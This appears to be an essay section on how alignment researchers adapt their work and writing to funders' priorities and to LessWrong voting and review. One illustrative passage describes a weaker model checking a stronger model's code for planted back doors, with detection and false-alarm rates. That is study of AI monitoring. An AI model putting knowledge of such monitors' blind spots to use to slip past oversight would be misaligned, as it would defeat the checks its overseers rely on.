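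Funders are also fairly well informed. *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, introduces a Coefficient Giving programme officer who used to be a research scientist at a safety laboratory. *Closing the LTFF*, a departing manager's account of why the Long-Term Future Fund shut, describes how the fund deliberately relied on people who spent most of their time doing the kind of work it supported. But an expert with 200 applications to read may have only a few minutes for each. SFF requires its Recommenders to skim every eligible application, but not to evaluate each one fully. Applicants who expect a skim have little reason to prepare for probing questions about individual steps in their argument.

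The audience should also care about accuracy. Funders presumably do, since nobody gains from paying for useless research, but they can't reward it. Suppose one applicant honestly gives her project a 5% chance of influencing how companies train their models, and another gives an equally good project 40%. The funder has to decide on funding before any result can show which applicant was better calibrated. The forecasting tournament could reward honest probabilities because its questions closed within months.

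Before making a grant, funders have to judge the applicant's reasoning because there are no results yet, so they meet the condition that the audience should care about process. But Patil and colleagues warned that much of the benefit found in the laboratory may have come from participants not knowing what would count as good reasoning. Grant applicants, however, know roughly what a good theory of change looks like and can read examples. After the grant, a funder that pays by milestone judges something closer to results, but what it can observe is a finished paper or a working prototype, which is a poor substitute for a safer AI system.

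Funders most clearly fail the condition that their views be unknown. Coefficient Giving marked its favourites with stars, and Tallinn publishes his priorities. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* was less directive. It welcomed projects outside the list and explained that some areas had longer descriptions only because staff or their collaborators had worked on them more. Applicants may still reasonably suspect that reviewers will be more comfortable with those areas. Open Philanthropy also acknowledged that its list favoured areas its evaluators knew well and wasn't an objective ranking. This candour is useful to applicants, but they also learn from it more precisely which view to adopt.

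Some applicants learn about their audience before they form their views, but others learn about it afterward. A physicist might read the list of 21 areas before having any opinion about alignment, which is the better order, according to the experiments. But someone who has published five papers on one method has been committed to it for years by the time they read the list.

### Choosing a topic

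The social contingency model predicts that people will conform when they know what their audience thinks and haven't yet committed themselves. This suggests that researchers will move towards funders' published priorities when they choose a topic, and that newcomers will move furthest. Some of this movement will probably be sincere, since even people's private notes shifted in the 1989 experiment on political attitudes. For example, a newcomer who spends a week with Coefficient Giving's guide, which explains the problems in each area and lists example projects that staff would be excited to fund, may come to believe that the starred topics are more important.

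Moving towards the funder's view can also improve a researcher's choice of question. A programme officer who has read hundreds of proposals probably knows better than a newcomer which questions are already crowded. But if the officer is wrong, many researchers may make the same mistake, and the officer may then read their proposals as independent support for that view.

Scientists in other fields report that constraints on their funding affect what they research. Fast Grants gave scientists money for research on COVID-19 within days of a short application. Its founders, Patrick Collison, Tyler Cowen and Patrick Hsu, surveyed the recipients and published the results in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021). 78% said they would change their research programme "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding without constraints. Asked how, 81% said they would be more ambitious, 62% would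 work outside their usual field, and 44% would pursue more hypotheses that others think unlikely.

The survey has no comparison group, and people may exaggerate when asked what they would do with hypothetical freedom. "Constraints" also covers more than which topics funders prefer, since a biologist may only want to move money from equipment to salaries. Still, if four in five of these scientists would change course substantially, then many of them know they are not working on what they think best. They have changed their work but not their beliefs, which is a milder kind of conformity than the one in the private notes.

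Established researchers may be hard to move to new topics. Kyle Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to estimate that drawing scientists even slightly towards the topics of targeted calls took substantial funding. Alignment researchers probably switch more easily than biologists, because they need no animal colonies or special equipment and much of their work involves running experiments on existing language models. Many are also at the start of their careers. Funders will therefore probably have a large effect on newcomers and a modest one on people with their own research programme.

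Measuring how much work is done on each topic before and after a call for proposals would help test whether researchers follow the list. If they do, work on the starred areas should grow faster than work on the unmarked ones, and work on the three areas with daggers should stagnate. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison. It could also mislead, because staff star topics that already look promising, and those might have grown without any call.

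Some funders deliberately avoid steering applicants. EA Funds observes that much early funding starts with a funder who has a view of what should exist and then looks for someone to build it. For its Transformative AI Fund, it prefers open applications and expects many of its best grants to go to projects it wouldn't have thought to request. Applicants then have no list of requested projects to follow, but they still know what the fund's managers have written, funded and praised elsewhere.

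### Writing the proposal

Writing a proposal should encourage both self-criticism and strategic wording. Applicants don't know exactly which objections a reviewer will have, so they have a reason to look for weaknesses in their experimental plan. But they do know that the reviewer wants to hear how the work reduces the risks from AI, and the easiest response is to tell a good story.

In *Grant applications and grand narratives*, an applicant objects to a question asked by both the Long-Term Future Fund and Lightspeed Grants. It asked what impact the project would have on the world, how the applicant would know whether it had achieved its goal, and what its path to impact was. To the applicant, this seemed to call for a grand account of how the project would measurably reduce the risk of human extinction, when the actual projects were narrow, such as testing vegans in the effective altruism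 community for nutritional deficiencies. An alignment researcher who wants to find out why one interpretability method fails on one kind of model is in much the same position. An honest answer would be that the result might help a few other researchers, who might then build something useful. That may look weak to a reviewer who has just read three proposals that promise to make superintelligence safe.

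Grantmakers evidently see many applicants oversell their projects, since they advise against it. Tom Barnes, a grantmaker at the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports projects that build the effective altruism community, recommends describing a project's strengths and weaknesses honestly instead of trying to sell it. *Things I often tell people about applying to EA Funds*, by a guest manager at the same fund, says that a quick, unpolished application is fine and should take under two hours. The advice is sensible, but applicants have to decide whether to believe it. An applicant who lists three weaknesses when rivals list none is relying on the reviewer to know that the rivals' projects have weaknesses too.

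In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, about a new funding platform that uses SFF's method, an SFF evaluator says SFF is unusually good at getting everybody to agree not to game the system and at shutting out those who try. This suggests that some people do try, and that a funder can act against it.

Reviewers may also discourage unusual ideas without meaning to. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and Christoph Riedl (2016) ran an experiment within a real competition for research grants at a leading medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 expert reviewers, who gave 2,130 scores in total without knowing who had written the proposals. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had never appeared together in the earlier literature.

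Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own speciality, probably because specialists notice more faults. The speciality result is quite secure, because reviewers were assigned at random and specialists and outsiders scored the same proposals. The novelty result is harder to interpret, because nobody can assign novelty at random and some of the novel proposals may have deserved their low scores. Either way, if novelty lowers scores, applicants are safer presenting a familiar idea with one new feature.

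UK AISI asked for originality beyond incremental improvements, but also for clearly defined objectives, a realistic plan and expected outcomes. An application had to pass every criterion. The outcomes of a really new idea are hard to predict. A researcher can meet all the criteria by proposing work that is already half finished, because its outcomes are easy to predict and it is still new to outsiders.

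The way a fund combines its reviewers' scores also matters. At the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, one manager investigates an application, writes an assessment and scores it from −5 to +5. Other managers read the assessment before adding their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold of roughly 2.5 to 3. A proposal that three managers score at 3 would pass, but one that a single manager loves, with scores of 5, 1 and 1, would average 2.3 and fail. The later scorers also know what the first one thinks, and people tend to conform in that situation. At SFF, according to *Closing the LTFF*, evaluators rank projects and funders decide how much to defer to each evaluator, so one enthusiastic evaluator can be enough to get a project funded. Applicants who understand this difference have more reason to send a strange proposal to SFF.

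The Alignment Project's Research Sponsors had a more complicated influence. A sponsor asks questions while the applicant can still change the plan, which is the right time for self-criticism. The institute also kept sponsors off the final panel to avoid what it called advocacy bias, so pleasing the sponsor didn't guarantee the grant. But applicants soon learn their sponsor's opinions, and the sponsor comes from the institution providing the money. When applicants spend three weeks with a sponsor to "sharpen their theory of change", they may discover a gap in their reasoning or learn to express it the way the institute does, and either would make the finished proposal look better.

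Most applicants never got that far, since at most about one in eight reached the shortlist. About six in ten of those shortlisted received a grant. The institute therefore did most of its selecting from a short written form, before anyone had asked the applicant a question. It gave no individual feedback to those it rejected, so applying could improve their judgment only through what they thought of while filling in the form.

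### Reporting and asking for more

By the time researchers report on a project, they have committed to a plan and spent the funder's money on it, so the accountability model predicts defensive bolstering, in which people justify their earlier decisions instead of reconsidering them. For example, a team that promised a method for detecting deception in language models may find after four months that it works on older models but fails on the newest. If its next payment depends on a milestone, the easiest course is to finish evaluating the method on the older models and describe the failure as a direction for future work.

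Like Fox and Staw's insecure administrators, the team may be judging its own situation correctly. It may know that the method is a dead end and still see no advantage in saying so first. Losing a renewal can also make it harder to get money elsewhere, because the next funder may treat the loss as evidence against the team. On its older form, SFF invited organisations to name earlier funders who had reduced their support and, if they could, to explain why.

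The best evidence on gentler renewal comes from biology. *Incentives and Creativity*, by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso (2011), compared two ways of funding elite scientists in the United States. In the period studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction, was lenient at the first review, and gradually reduced funding for those it didn't renew. NIH grants typically lasted three to five years and paid for a specific project, and scientists whose project had gone badly struggled to renew them. The study followed 73 scientists the institute appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants.

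After adjusting for earlier achievements, the researchers estimated that a Hughes appointment led scientists to publish 39% more papers, and 96% more papers in the most cited 1%. The appointed scientists also had more failures, publishing 35% more papers that drew fewer citations than anything they had written before their appointment. Their papers also used more new keywords.

The institute chose these scientists for their promise, and no statistical adjustment can fully rule out that they would have done better anyway. But their failures make the study persuasive, because better scientists with unchanged habits should have had fewer failures. Taking bigger risks explains both the successes and the failures. However, the institute's scientists also had generous, flexible funding, so the study can't show how much was due to the tolerance of failure.

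EA Funds describes its new fund as tolerant of failure and expects most of its grants to yield little or nothing. But a fund can accept failures across its portfolio and still never fund a failed grantee again. The biologists, by contrast, had a good chance of keeping their own positions after a poor first term. A researcher deciding whether to report a dead end will care about their own chance of being funded again.

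Bolstering should therefore be strongest where the same funder sets milestones, checks them and decides on further funding. It should be weaker at SFF, whose new Recommenders didn't approve the original plan and have no stake in defending it. However, if a funder doesn't follow up, neither it nor its future applicants can learn which theories of impact turned out to be wrong. The evidence for this prediction is weaker than for the one about topics, since the laboratory evidence for bolstering depends heavily on one experiment and no study of alignment grants has tested the prediction.

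### Changed beliefs, careful wording, or selection

Grantees' reports may all reflect a funder's priorities because the grantees have learned its vocabulary, or because it chose people who already agreed with it. The funder may still conclude that it has persuaded them.

Selection alone can produce a lot of agreement with a funder, even if no applicant changes their opinions or their proposal. Suppose 100 people apply, 30 of them with projects on the funder's favourite topics. If the funder accepts 20% of those and 5% of the rest, it will fund on average 6 favoured projects and 3.5 others. Favoured topics then make up 30% of the applications but 63% of the funded work. If the rejected applicants leave for other jobs, the whole field will drift towards the funder's view in a few years.

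Funders select applicants partly for familiarity with the funders' views. In Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals* on AI governance, staff wrote that knowing their perspective would probably improve an applicant's chances. They added that strong applicants might disagree with them, and in the current version, from Coefficient Giving, staff write that they disagree with each other on many points. A reviewer with 300 words to go on may find it hard to tell whether an applicant holds a view or only knows it. According to MATS, Coefficient Giving's technical safety team also pitches potential grantees on neglected topics. Those who accept may have been persuaded, or may already have wanted to work on the topic.

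The three explanations call for different remedies. If researchers are only wording their views carefully, a confidential survey would show what they think. If their beliefs have changed, a survey wouldn't help, and the funder would need advisers who hadn't read its list. If selection is responsible, persuading applicants to be frank would achieve nothing, and the funder would have to accept different people.

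A funder could test at little cost why researchers' proposals match its priorities. Before publishing its next list of priority areas, it could pay a third party to ask several hundred researchers, in confidence, to rank the areas by importance, and to ask again after the call for proposals and after the funding decisions. Changes in the private rankings would suggest that researchers' beliefs had changed. A gap between someone's private ranking and their proposal would suggest that they had only worded the proposal to suit the funder. If successful applicants had agreed with the funder before the list came out, that would suggest selection. Repeating the survey a year later, among people who no longer depended on the funder, would also show whether any changes in belief had reversed.

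So far, the direct evidence from the field consists mostly of individual accounts. In one of the frankest, *Closing the LTFF*, a departing fund manager recalls that some of the most exciting grants were legally awkward or risky to the reputation of the charity that hosted the fund, and admits to gradually "shaping what I was willing to consider" around its operations. The constraint concerned law and reputation, not theories about AI, but it affected which grants the manager would consider, before any question of how to describe them. If grantmakers adapt in this way to those above them, applicants, who depend on grantmakers, probably do too.

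More funders with different opinions would make conformity harder. Lightcone Commons, whose first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million, lets several donors and evaluators consider the same application. An applicant can't easily write one proposal that flatters all of them. But the donors include Tallinn, who also funds SFF, and Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, so there are fewer separate audiences than application forms.

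### The case for asking anyway

Funders still have good reason to ask for a theory of impact. Without one, they would have to rely on reputation, personal connections and the appeal of the topic, which would favour established people and hide weak plans. For example, a researcher may propose to make models safer with a training method that doubles the cost of running them. If the proposal states that companies will adopt the method, a reviewer can ask why they would pay for it. Otherwise, the question may not come up until the grant has been spent. Barnes considers an unclear theory of change a common fault in applications, and writes that it is very rare to see an applicant who has thought too much about the path to impact.

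Luke Muehlhauser made the more general argument in *Reasoning Transparency*, which Open Philanthropy published in 2017. He recommends that writers open with a summary of their main conclusions, indicate which considerations matter most to them, and state how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. This lets readers judge how far to change their own minds. A writer who has only a hunch should say so, and needn't construct an argument after the fact. This partly answers the worry that people drop good intuitions because they can't explain them. A researcher can be transparent by writing "I have run forty experiments like this and expect this one to work, but I can't tell you why," and a reviewer can check the forty experiments.

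Muehlhauser's advice is better suited to an analyst whose employer wants the truth than to an applicant who needs the money. Funders can narrow this difference by asking for information that is hard to turn into a sales pitch. SFF partly did this in its older form by encouraging organisations to put numbers on their uncertainty, such as being 60% sure of one thing and 80% sure of another, and to guess why other funders had turned them down. But the numbers concerned how they would spend the money. Funders could apply the same idea to the research by asking which step in the theory of impact is most likely to fail, since an applicant who answered "none" would look careless.

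Before the grant begins, a funder could also ask the applicant what result would persuade them to abandon the project, and agree to count finding it as a completed milestone. The team whose deception detector failed in month four would then be paid for reporting the failure and would not need to defend its original plan.

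## How are alignment researchers likely to respond to forum readers?

Alignment researchers also have to justify their work to people who don't fund it. Many of them publish on LessWrong, a discussion site Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009 for people who want to reason better, or on the Alignment Forum, which the same team runs for researchers in the field. Alignment Forum posts automatically appear on LessWrong too. Unlike funders, who read proposals in private, forum readers can object within minutes, and everyone can see how the author responds.

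### How the forums judge a post

| Form of judgment | What people judge | When |
|---|---|---|
| Karma votes | Whether they want to see more writing like this | From the first minutes |
| Comments | The reasoning, the conclusion or both | Mostly in the first days |
| Agreement votes | Whether a comment is right | After someone has commented |
| Curation | Whether moderators find the post insightful or important | Usually later, if at all |
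| Yearly review | Whether the post has proved valuable | One to two years later |

All of these judgments come after publication. They can still improve a post, because an author who expects sharp comments has a reason to look for flaws in the draft. Authors can also show a draft to colleagues first, but they don't have to.

According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary karma vote is worth one point from a new user and two from a user with 1,000 karma. People whose writing has been popular therefore have more influence over what becomes popular next.

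It's also hard to tell what a vote means. In *Thoughts on voting as approve/disapprove and agree/disagree*, the head of LessWrong described feeling torn between upvoting a comment to encourage its author and downvoting it because its argument was flawed. He wrote that many people upvoted only what they agreed with, which gave a strong advantage to arguments for conclusions that readers already held. LessWrong has since added separate agreement votes, which don't affect karma, but only for comments. A post still gets a single score for both its reasoning and its conclusion.

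Moderators also select about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to more than 30,000 subscribers. The yearly review is slower and more thorough. *Are we full of bullshit?*, a LessWrong team member's introduction to the review of posts from 2024, explains that quick experiments can't settle most questions on the site, so the site needs another way to check whether posts that once excited everyone still make sense.

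In the first phase of the review, voters have 500 points to spend on posts, and stronger votes use disproportionately more points. A vote of strength 1 uses 1 point and a vote of strength 9 uses 45, so nobody can give a strength-9 vote to more than eleven posts. A month of written reviews follows, then a final vote. The organisers ask reviewers for specifics, such as how a post changed their plans or what misunderstanding it caused. They also don't publish running totals of the nomination votes, to discourage strategic voting, according to *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review*.

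Few posts reach the final stage of LessWrong's annual review. *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* reports that users wrote 4,826 posts in 2024 and nominated 671, of which 196 became finalists and 50 entered the site's "best of" list. Ninety-four people wrote reviews and 363 voted. An author can therefore expect a karma score the same day, but only about a one-in-seven chance of nomination more than a year later. *The 2023 LessWrong Review* says the review is partly meant to reward more timeless and important writing, but such a distant and unlikely reward probably has little influence on how people write.

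The review is also better at finding good posts than at exposing bad ones. One user complained that it doesn't try to falsify anything, and proposed an "anti-review" of posts that were popular but turned out to be false or confused. Another replied that anyone can find these by looking for posts that got many upvotes but did badly in the review. That list would also include posts that were correct but soon out of date. A third user pointed out that critics have a reason to stay silent, because a post needs at least one review to reach the final vote and even a hostile review counts. But the site displays a critical review beside a winning post if the review has at least 10 karma. It displayed one beside a leading post on AI control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned.

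### How well readers meet the conditions for self-criticism

Forum readers meet some of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions better than funders do. They have a legitimate reason to ask questions, since the author has invited them to read the post, and on the Alignment Forum many of them do similar research. They can also question one step of an argument at length, which a grantmaker with 200 applications can't do.

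It is less clear whether readers care mainly about accuracy. The site exists for that purpose, but *The LessWrong 2022 Review*, written by its organisers, describes everyday life as full of fads and "chasing the sweet taste of karma and social approval". Commenters can judge an author's process for reaching a conclusion, but a karma score doesn't show whether voters liked the process or the conclusion.

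Authors know some of their readers' views but not others. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* lists the posts from that year with the most nomination votes, which include "AGI Ruin", a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer", which disputes parts of it, and "Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case". An author writing about the likelihood of catastrophe can therefore expect informed objections from both sides. However, nearly all of these readers think the question is important. A post arguing that alignment research is pointless because AI will be harmless would face a much more predictable audience, and anyone can look up how earlier posts of that kind scored.

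Like grant applicants, some authors still have an open mind when they start thinking about their audience, while others settled on a view long before.

The accountability model therefore predicts that authors will be most self-critical about a post's technical details, where they can't guess who will object or to what. It also predicts that they will conform more on questions in the same post where the forum's majority view is well known, and that they will defend themselves most once the post is public.

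### From draft to dispute

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a weaker AI model can safely check code written by a stronger one. She plants a back door in each of 50 programs. A back door is a hidden flaw that lets an intruder in. The weaker model finds 45 of the 50, and she drafts a post concluding that companies could let powerful models write their code if a weaker model inspects it.

Before publishing, she imagines the comments and realizes that somebody is bound to ask how often the checker raises false alarms, which she hasn't tested. She runs it on programs without back doors, and it flags 5% of them. If one program in a thousand contains a back door, the checker will raise about 55 false alarms for every back door it catches. She adds this to the post and weakens her conclusion. This preemptive self-criticism has improved her research before anyone has read it.

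She also remembers that many readers doubt whether experiments on current models reveal much about superintelligent ones, so she adds a paragraph saying that her method would certainly fail against a superintelligence. She may well be right, but she hasn't examined the question, and she added the paragraph to make the post easier to accept. This is conformity, though readers couldn't tell from the post that it differs from her correction about false alarms.

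After she publishes, a commenter points out that 30 of her 50 back doors came from a public collection, which the checker may have seen in training. The checker found all 30 of these but only 15 of the other 20, so its success rate on unfamiliar cases was 75%, not 90%. According to the model, she will now look for reasons why this doesn't matter. She might answer that 75% is still useful, that real attackers also reuse old tricks, or that the commenter has missed the point of the experiment. Each reply could be true, but considering only replies that save her conclusion would be the sign of defensive bolstering.

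Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety on LessWrong, thinks even great authors are probably quite strongly biased when they evaluate strong criticism. This bias matters more because authors with enough karma can moderate the comments on their own posts.

On a forum where readers admire people who change their minds, though, conceding may be the easiest way to stay acceptable. She could write "good catch, I've edited the post", win some upvotes, and leave the recommendation to companies as it was. A concession that changes a number but never the conclusion may well be a politer form of bolstering. The laboratory experiments didn't include an audience that openly rewards concessions, so they don't show whether she would bolster or concede.

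If nobody nominates the post a year later, the dispute will end there. People who read only the first version may keep quoting 90%.

### What visible votes do to readers and authors

Early votes could affect how later readers judge the researcher's post. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested this in *Social influence bias* (2013) by giving comments on a social news site a random first vote. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment and raised its final score by 25% on average. False downvotes attracted some further downvotes, but even more readers upvoted to correct them, so they had no lasting effect.

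The average score on the site was only 1.9, so a 25% increase is about half a point. But upvoted comments were also 30% more likely to reach a score of 10. More people voted on the comments the researchers had manipulated, which could have raised the scores without changing anyone's opinion. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Problem With Online Ratings*, Aral reported that the extra votes explained only part of the increase, because some people who would have voted negatively voted positively instead.

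Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a larger pair of experiments on Reddit. They randomly voted on about 93,000 posts and 96,000 comments and checked the scores four days later. An upvote raised the final score of posts by 11%, and a downvote lowered it by 5%. For comments, a downvote lowered the score by 37%, while an upvote made no clear difference. This is nearly the opposite of what Muchnik and colleagues found for comments. However, the averages are somewhat unreliable because a few comments had enormous scores, and some statistical tests did find that upvotes raised comments' scores.

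Another difference is that Muchnik's site ordered comments by time, while Reddit moved popular ones up the page. A downvoted comment on Reddit may have done badly because fewer people saw it and could correct an unfair vote. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) cites research in which visible votes affected popularity about half as much as an item's position did. Like Reddit, LessWrong gives popular posts more prominence.

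Muchnik and colleagues also found that herding varied by topic, occurring on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on those about economics or information technology. If forum readers behave similarly, early votes might distort their judgment of a post about whether to slow down AI more than their judgment of a post about a training method. This is a guess based on a study of one unnamed site.

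A LessWrong user raised the same concern about the site's own voting in *Meta*, while praising how members generally used karma. But nobody appears to have repeated the experiment there or published a careful analysis of its votes. Someone could analyze them without adding fake votes by adapting the method in *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025), which uses a statistical model to estimate how answers on question-and-answer sites would have fared in another position or with an even balance of earlier votes. The site could also hide scores for the first day, as Reddit has let its moderators do for comments since 2013.

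Most of this research is about voters, but how votes affect authors matters more for accountability. The best evidence on this again comes from other sites. In *How Do Peer Awards Motivate Creative Content?*, researchers anonymously gave Reddit's Gold Award to posts by 905 randomly chosen users. Recipients' later posts were longer, more frequent, and more similar to the rewarded post. The effects were strongest among newcomers. On an alignment forum, a newcomer whose first critique of interpretability research gets many upvotes might write more critiques instead of trying an experiment.

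Even a single upvote can keep people involved. In *Good Question!* (2026), Wachs, Röseler and colleagues upvoted randomly chosen questions on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, in an experiment with 22,856 users. Within four weeks, 18.4% of the upvoted users had answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. The experiment didn't measure the quality of what people wrote. If votes on LessWrong work the same way, authors who agree with readers will be slightly more likely to stay than those who disagree, and the forum's views could become more uniform without anybody changing their mind.

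*Does Positive Reinforcement Work?* (Lambert, Saha and Chandrasekharan, 2024) compared highly upvoted or awarded Reddit users with similar users who had received no such feedback. The first group's later posts scored 57% higher, which the paper reports as an improvement in quality. But a higher score means that readers liked the posts more. The users may have learned to write better, or they may have learned what the community wanted to hear. They also weren't randomly assigned to receive feedback, so some of the difference may come from talent that the matching didn't account for.

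### When readers reward doubt

Conformity is much harder to recognise when it means expressing the uncertainty that the majority admires than when it means agreeing with the majority about a policy. LessWrong posts often begin with an "epistemic status", a line where authors describe how sure they are or how much work they put in. An author who adds one may have looked hard for mistakes, or may just know that readers like to see it.

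*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), cross-posted to LessWrong, says that everything in it is significantly uncertain, then presents all six points in their strongest form, without caveats, for readability. That's a reasonable choice of style, and the author may have thought carefully about each point. But a general disclaimer covers all six equally, so readers can't tell which one the author would give up first.

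Integrative complexity doesn't help distinguish self-criticism from conformity here, because scorers ignore the writer's reason for mentioning another side. In the 1989 experiment, a rise in complexity was evidence of self-criticism because participants had no reason to think their audience wanted complexity. If forum readers expect caveats, the same rise could come from conformity.

Real doubt should be more specific than a disclaimer. Self-critical authors should be able to say which step is weakest and what result would prove it wrong. The researcher with the code checker met this standard when she reported her false alarms, but not when she added the paragraph about superintelligence. Even specific doubts can be strategic, though, because an author can admit a harmless weakness to draw attention away from a serious one.

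A better test is whether alignment writers express more doubt about the predictions that turn out to be wrong. Suppose they mark some predictions as 70% likely and others as 90% likely. The 70% predictions should come true less often if the numbers reflect what the writers believe, but the two kinds may come true equally often if the writers chose the numbers to sound modest. About 60 predictions of each kind would give a good chance of detecting the difference, which is more than most authors make but feasible for a whole forum. The predictions would also have to be about things that people can check, such as next year's models, so the test wouldn't cover doubts about superintelligence.

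Another sign of whether researchers' stated doubts are sincere is how they respond when a critic attacks a step they had called doubtful. People who sincerely doubted the step should be quicker to revise their conclusion than people who had expressed no doubt. If both groups defend their conclusions equally hard, the stated doubt probably had little to do with what they believed. Private notes and early drafts might help too, since doubts that appear only in the final version were probably added for the audience.

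Researchers could test whether a norm of admiring doubt makes alignment writers think or only conform by asking them to write an assessment of a research argument with a serious flaw planted in it. One group would expect readers who admire confidence, another would expect readers who admire doubt, and a third wouldn't know what its readers admire. If the second group wrote more caveats than the third but found the flaw no more often, the extra caveats would be conformity. If the second group found the flaw more often, the norm would be making people think.

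The second result is quite possible. Someone who has to name a weakness in every post may start looking for weaknesses, even if they first did it to please readers. Pressuring members into this habit can be worthwhile, as long as the community occasionally checks that the habit still finds mistakes.

### How alignment writers have behaved

There is little direct evidence on alignment writers, and it mostly consists of individual cases. Some writers reassess their work in public. The organiser of the 2024 review singled out one author's review of his own post and another user's review of a postmortem. These cases are encouraging, but nobody knows how many authors gave up a view without saying so. Counting public retractions would miss those authors, and it would also make a forum look more honest if its authors made more mistakes.

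The treatment of dissent is also mixed. The same organiser praised Zack Davis, the reviewer with whom voters disagreed most, and said that at least one of Davis's reviews had influenced the organiser's own vote, which few reviews had done. A dissenter can therefore earn respect on the site, but the disagreement is public, which may discourage less confident people.

A survey could show whether authors withhold their opinions. LessWrong users already run an unofficial census, which most recently opened in December 2025. They could use it to ask alignment researchers what they believe about a disputed question, what they think most readers believe, and whether they have ever decided against posting an opinion because of the likely reaction. If researchers often misjudged what most readers believe, some of them would be conforming to a view that few readers hold.

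Dai's *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025) lets us look more closely at one argument and how readers received it. Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and argues that they are unlikely to release an AI system while a legible problem remains unsolved. Solving legible problems therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time for illegible ones, so it may do little good or even cause harm. Making an illegible problem legible gives leaders a reason to wait, which Dai considers almost as good as solving it.

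Readers soon disputed the assumption that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Another expected competition to push companies into releasing a system even if they knew it had a 20% chance of catastrophic problems.

Dai answered one such objection by changing the argument to be about "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment" instead of legible ones. This may be a useful clarification or a case of bolstering, and it's hard to tell which from the reply alone. The new version is easier to defend but claims less, since solving a problem that is holding back a release will obviously help bring the release forward. It's unclear how many problems hold back releases, and if few do, the argument gives most alignment researchers little reason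 to change their work.

Readers also asked for examples. Dai at first declined to put any in the post, because people who couldn't see an illegible problem would dismiss the example and get distracted from the argument. Within a week he published a list in *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. Criticism after publication drew out information that the original post lacked, which the simple prediction of bolstering would not lead us to expect. One reader also reported that the post made them care slightly less about protecting against chemical, biological and nuclear threats from AI.

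A moderator curated the post and asked for more pushback from people who work on legible problems. At one point, the post had six agreement votes and no disagreement votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, and a comment suggested that there might be surprisingly little disagreement. Six votes are too few to establish that, because even if three in ten voters disagreed, the first six would all agree about 12% of the time. The people most likely to disagree, those working on legible problems at AI companies, may also have been too busy to vote or unwilling to argue in public.

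### Must researchers be able to state their reasons?

Dai's post also bears on a wider dispute about how explicit researchers should have to make their reasoning. He wrote that his argument had been guiding his priorities intuitively, and that he put it into words only on the day he posted it. He had been trying to work out why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field.

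People who ask for explicit reasons can point out that, as long as Dai had only a feeling, nobody could question the assumption that leaders would wait. Dai agrees with them. When readers replied that many people in the field already understood the point implicitly, he answered that an unstated reason can't persuade anyone to change direction. He considered failing to write down such reasoning almost as bad as missing it altogether.

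Explicit reasoning also helped readers see where they actually disagreed. One reader cited a 2023 talk by Buck Shlegeris that, in their view, already contained the core of the argument. The reader suggested that Dai and researchers who study current AI systems agree about the logic but disagree about which problems company leaders already understand, and which ones leaders will come to understand on their own before releasing very powerful systems. People can look for evidence on both questions.

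Defenders of unexplained research can point to the same history, because Dai might have dropped his priorities, or replaced his reasons with ones that were easier to state, if he had felt obliged to justify them earlier. One commenter was most worried about society's filters for what counts as a "real problem", and asked whether people could even recognise the harm done by demanding legible problems. Dai agreed that this might be the most important illegible problem. His argument therefore supports both sides, since he wants people to state their reasons but also thinks that the problems hardest to explain to researchers and funders are likely to be neglected.

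Another commenter complained that people are scared out of thinking about alignment in new and concrete ways by the belief that advancing AI capabilities is close to the worst thing anyone can do. Other users disagreed, thinking the danger from advancing capabilities was greater than the loss of good ideas. If the complaint is right, the audience affects research before anyone writes a draft, because people abandon a line of thought once they imagine having to defend it.

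The sceptics reply that many neglected problems deserve to be neglected. One warned that Dai's post might draw scarce talent from urgent work into "fruitless navel-gazing", and asked for examples of problems that once looked like navel-gazing but later proved important. This is a fair request, because a researcher with a pointless obsession can say that others don't understand yet, just as one with a deep insight can, and neither has had much feedback on questions about future AI systems.

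The two sides disagree less than they seem to if how much an author must explain depends on what the author wants from readers. An author who reports a strange result or an unexplained hunch, and asks for nothing, can reasonably give reasons later. But telling a hundred researchers that their work may be harmful is asking them to change their careers, so an author who does this owes them an argument they can check. Karma scores don't reflect this difference, but commenters can, by asking the first author what might explain the hunch and the second what would prove the argument wrong.
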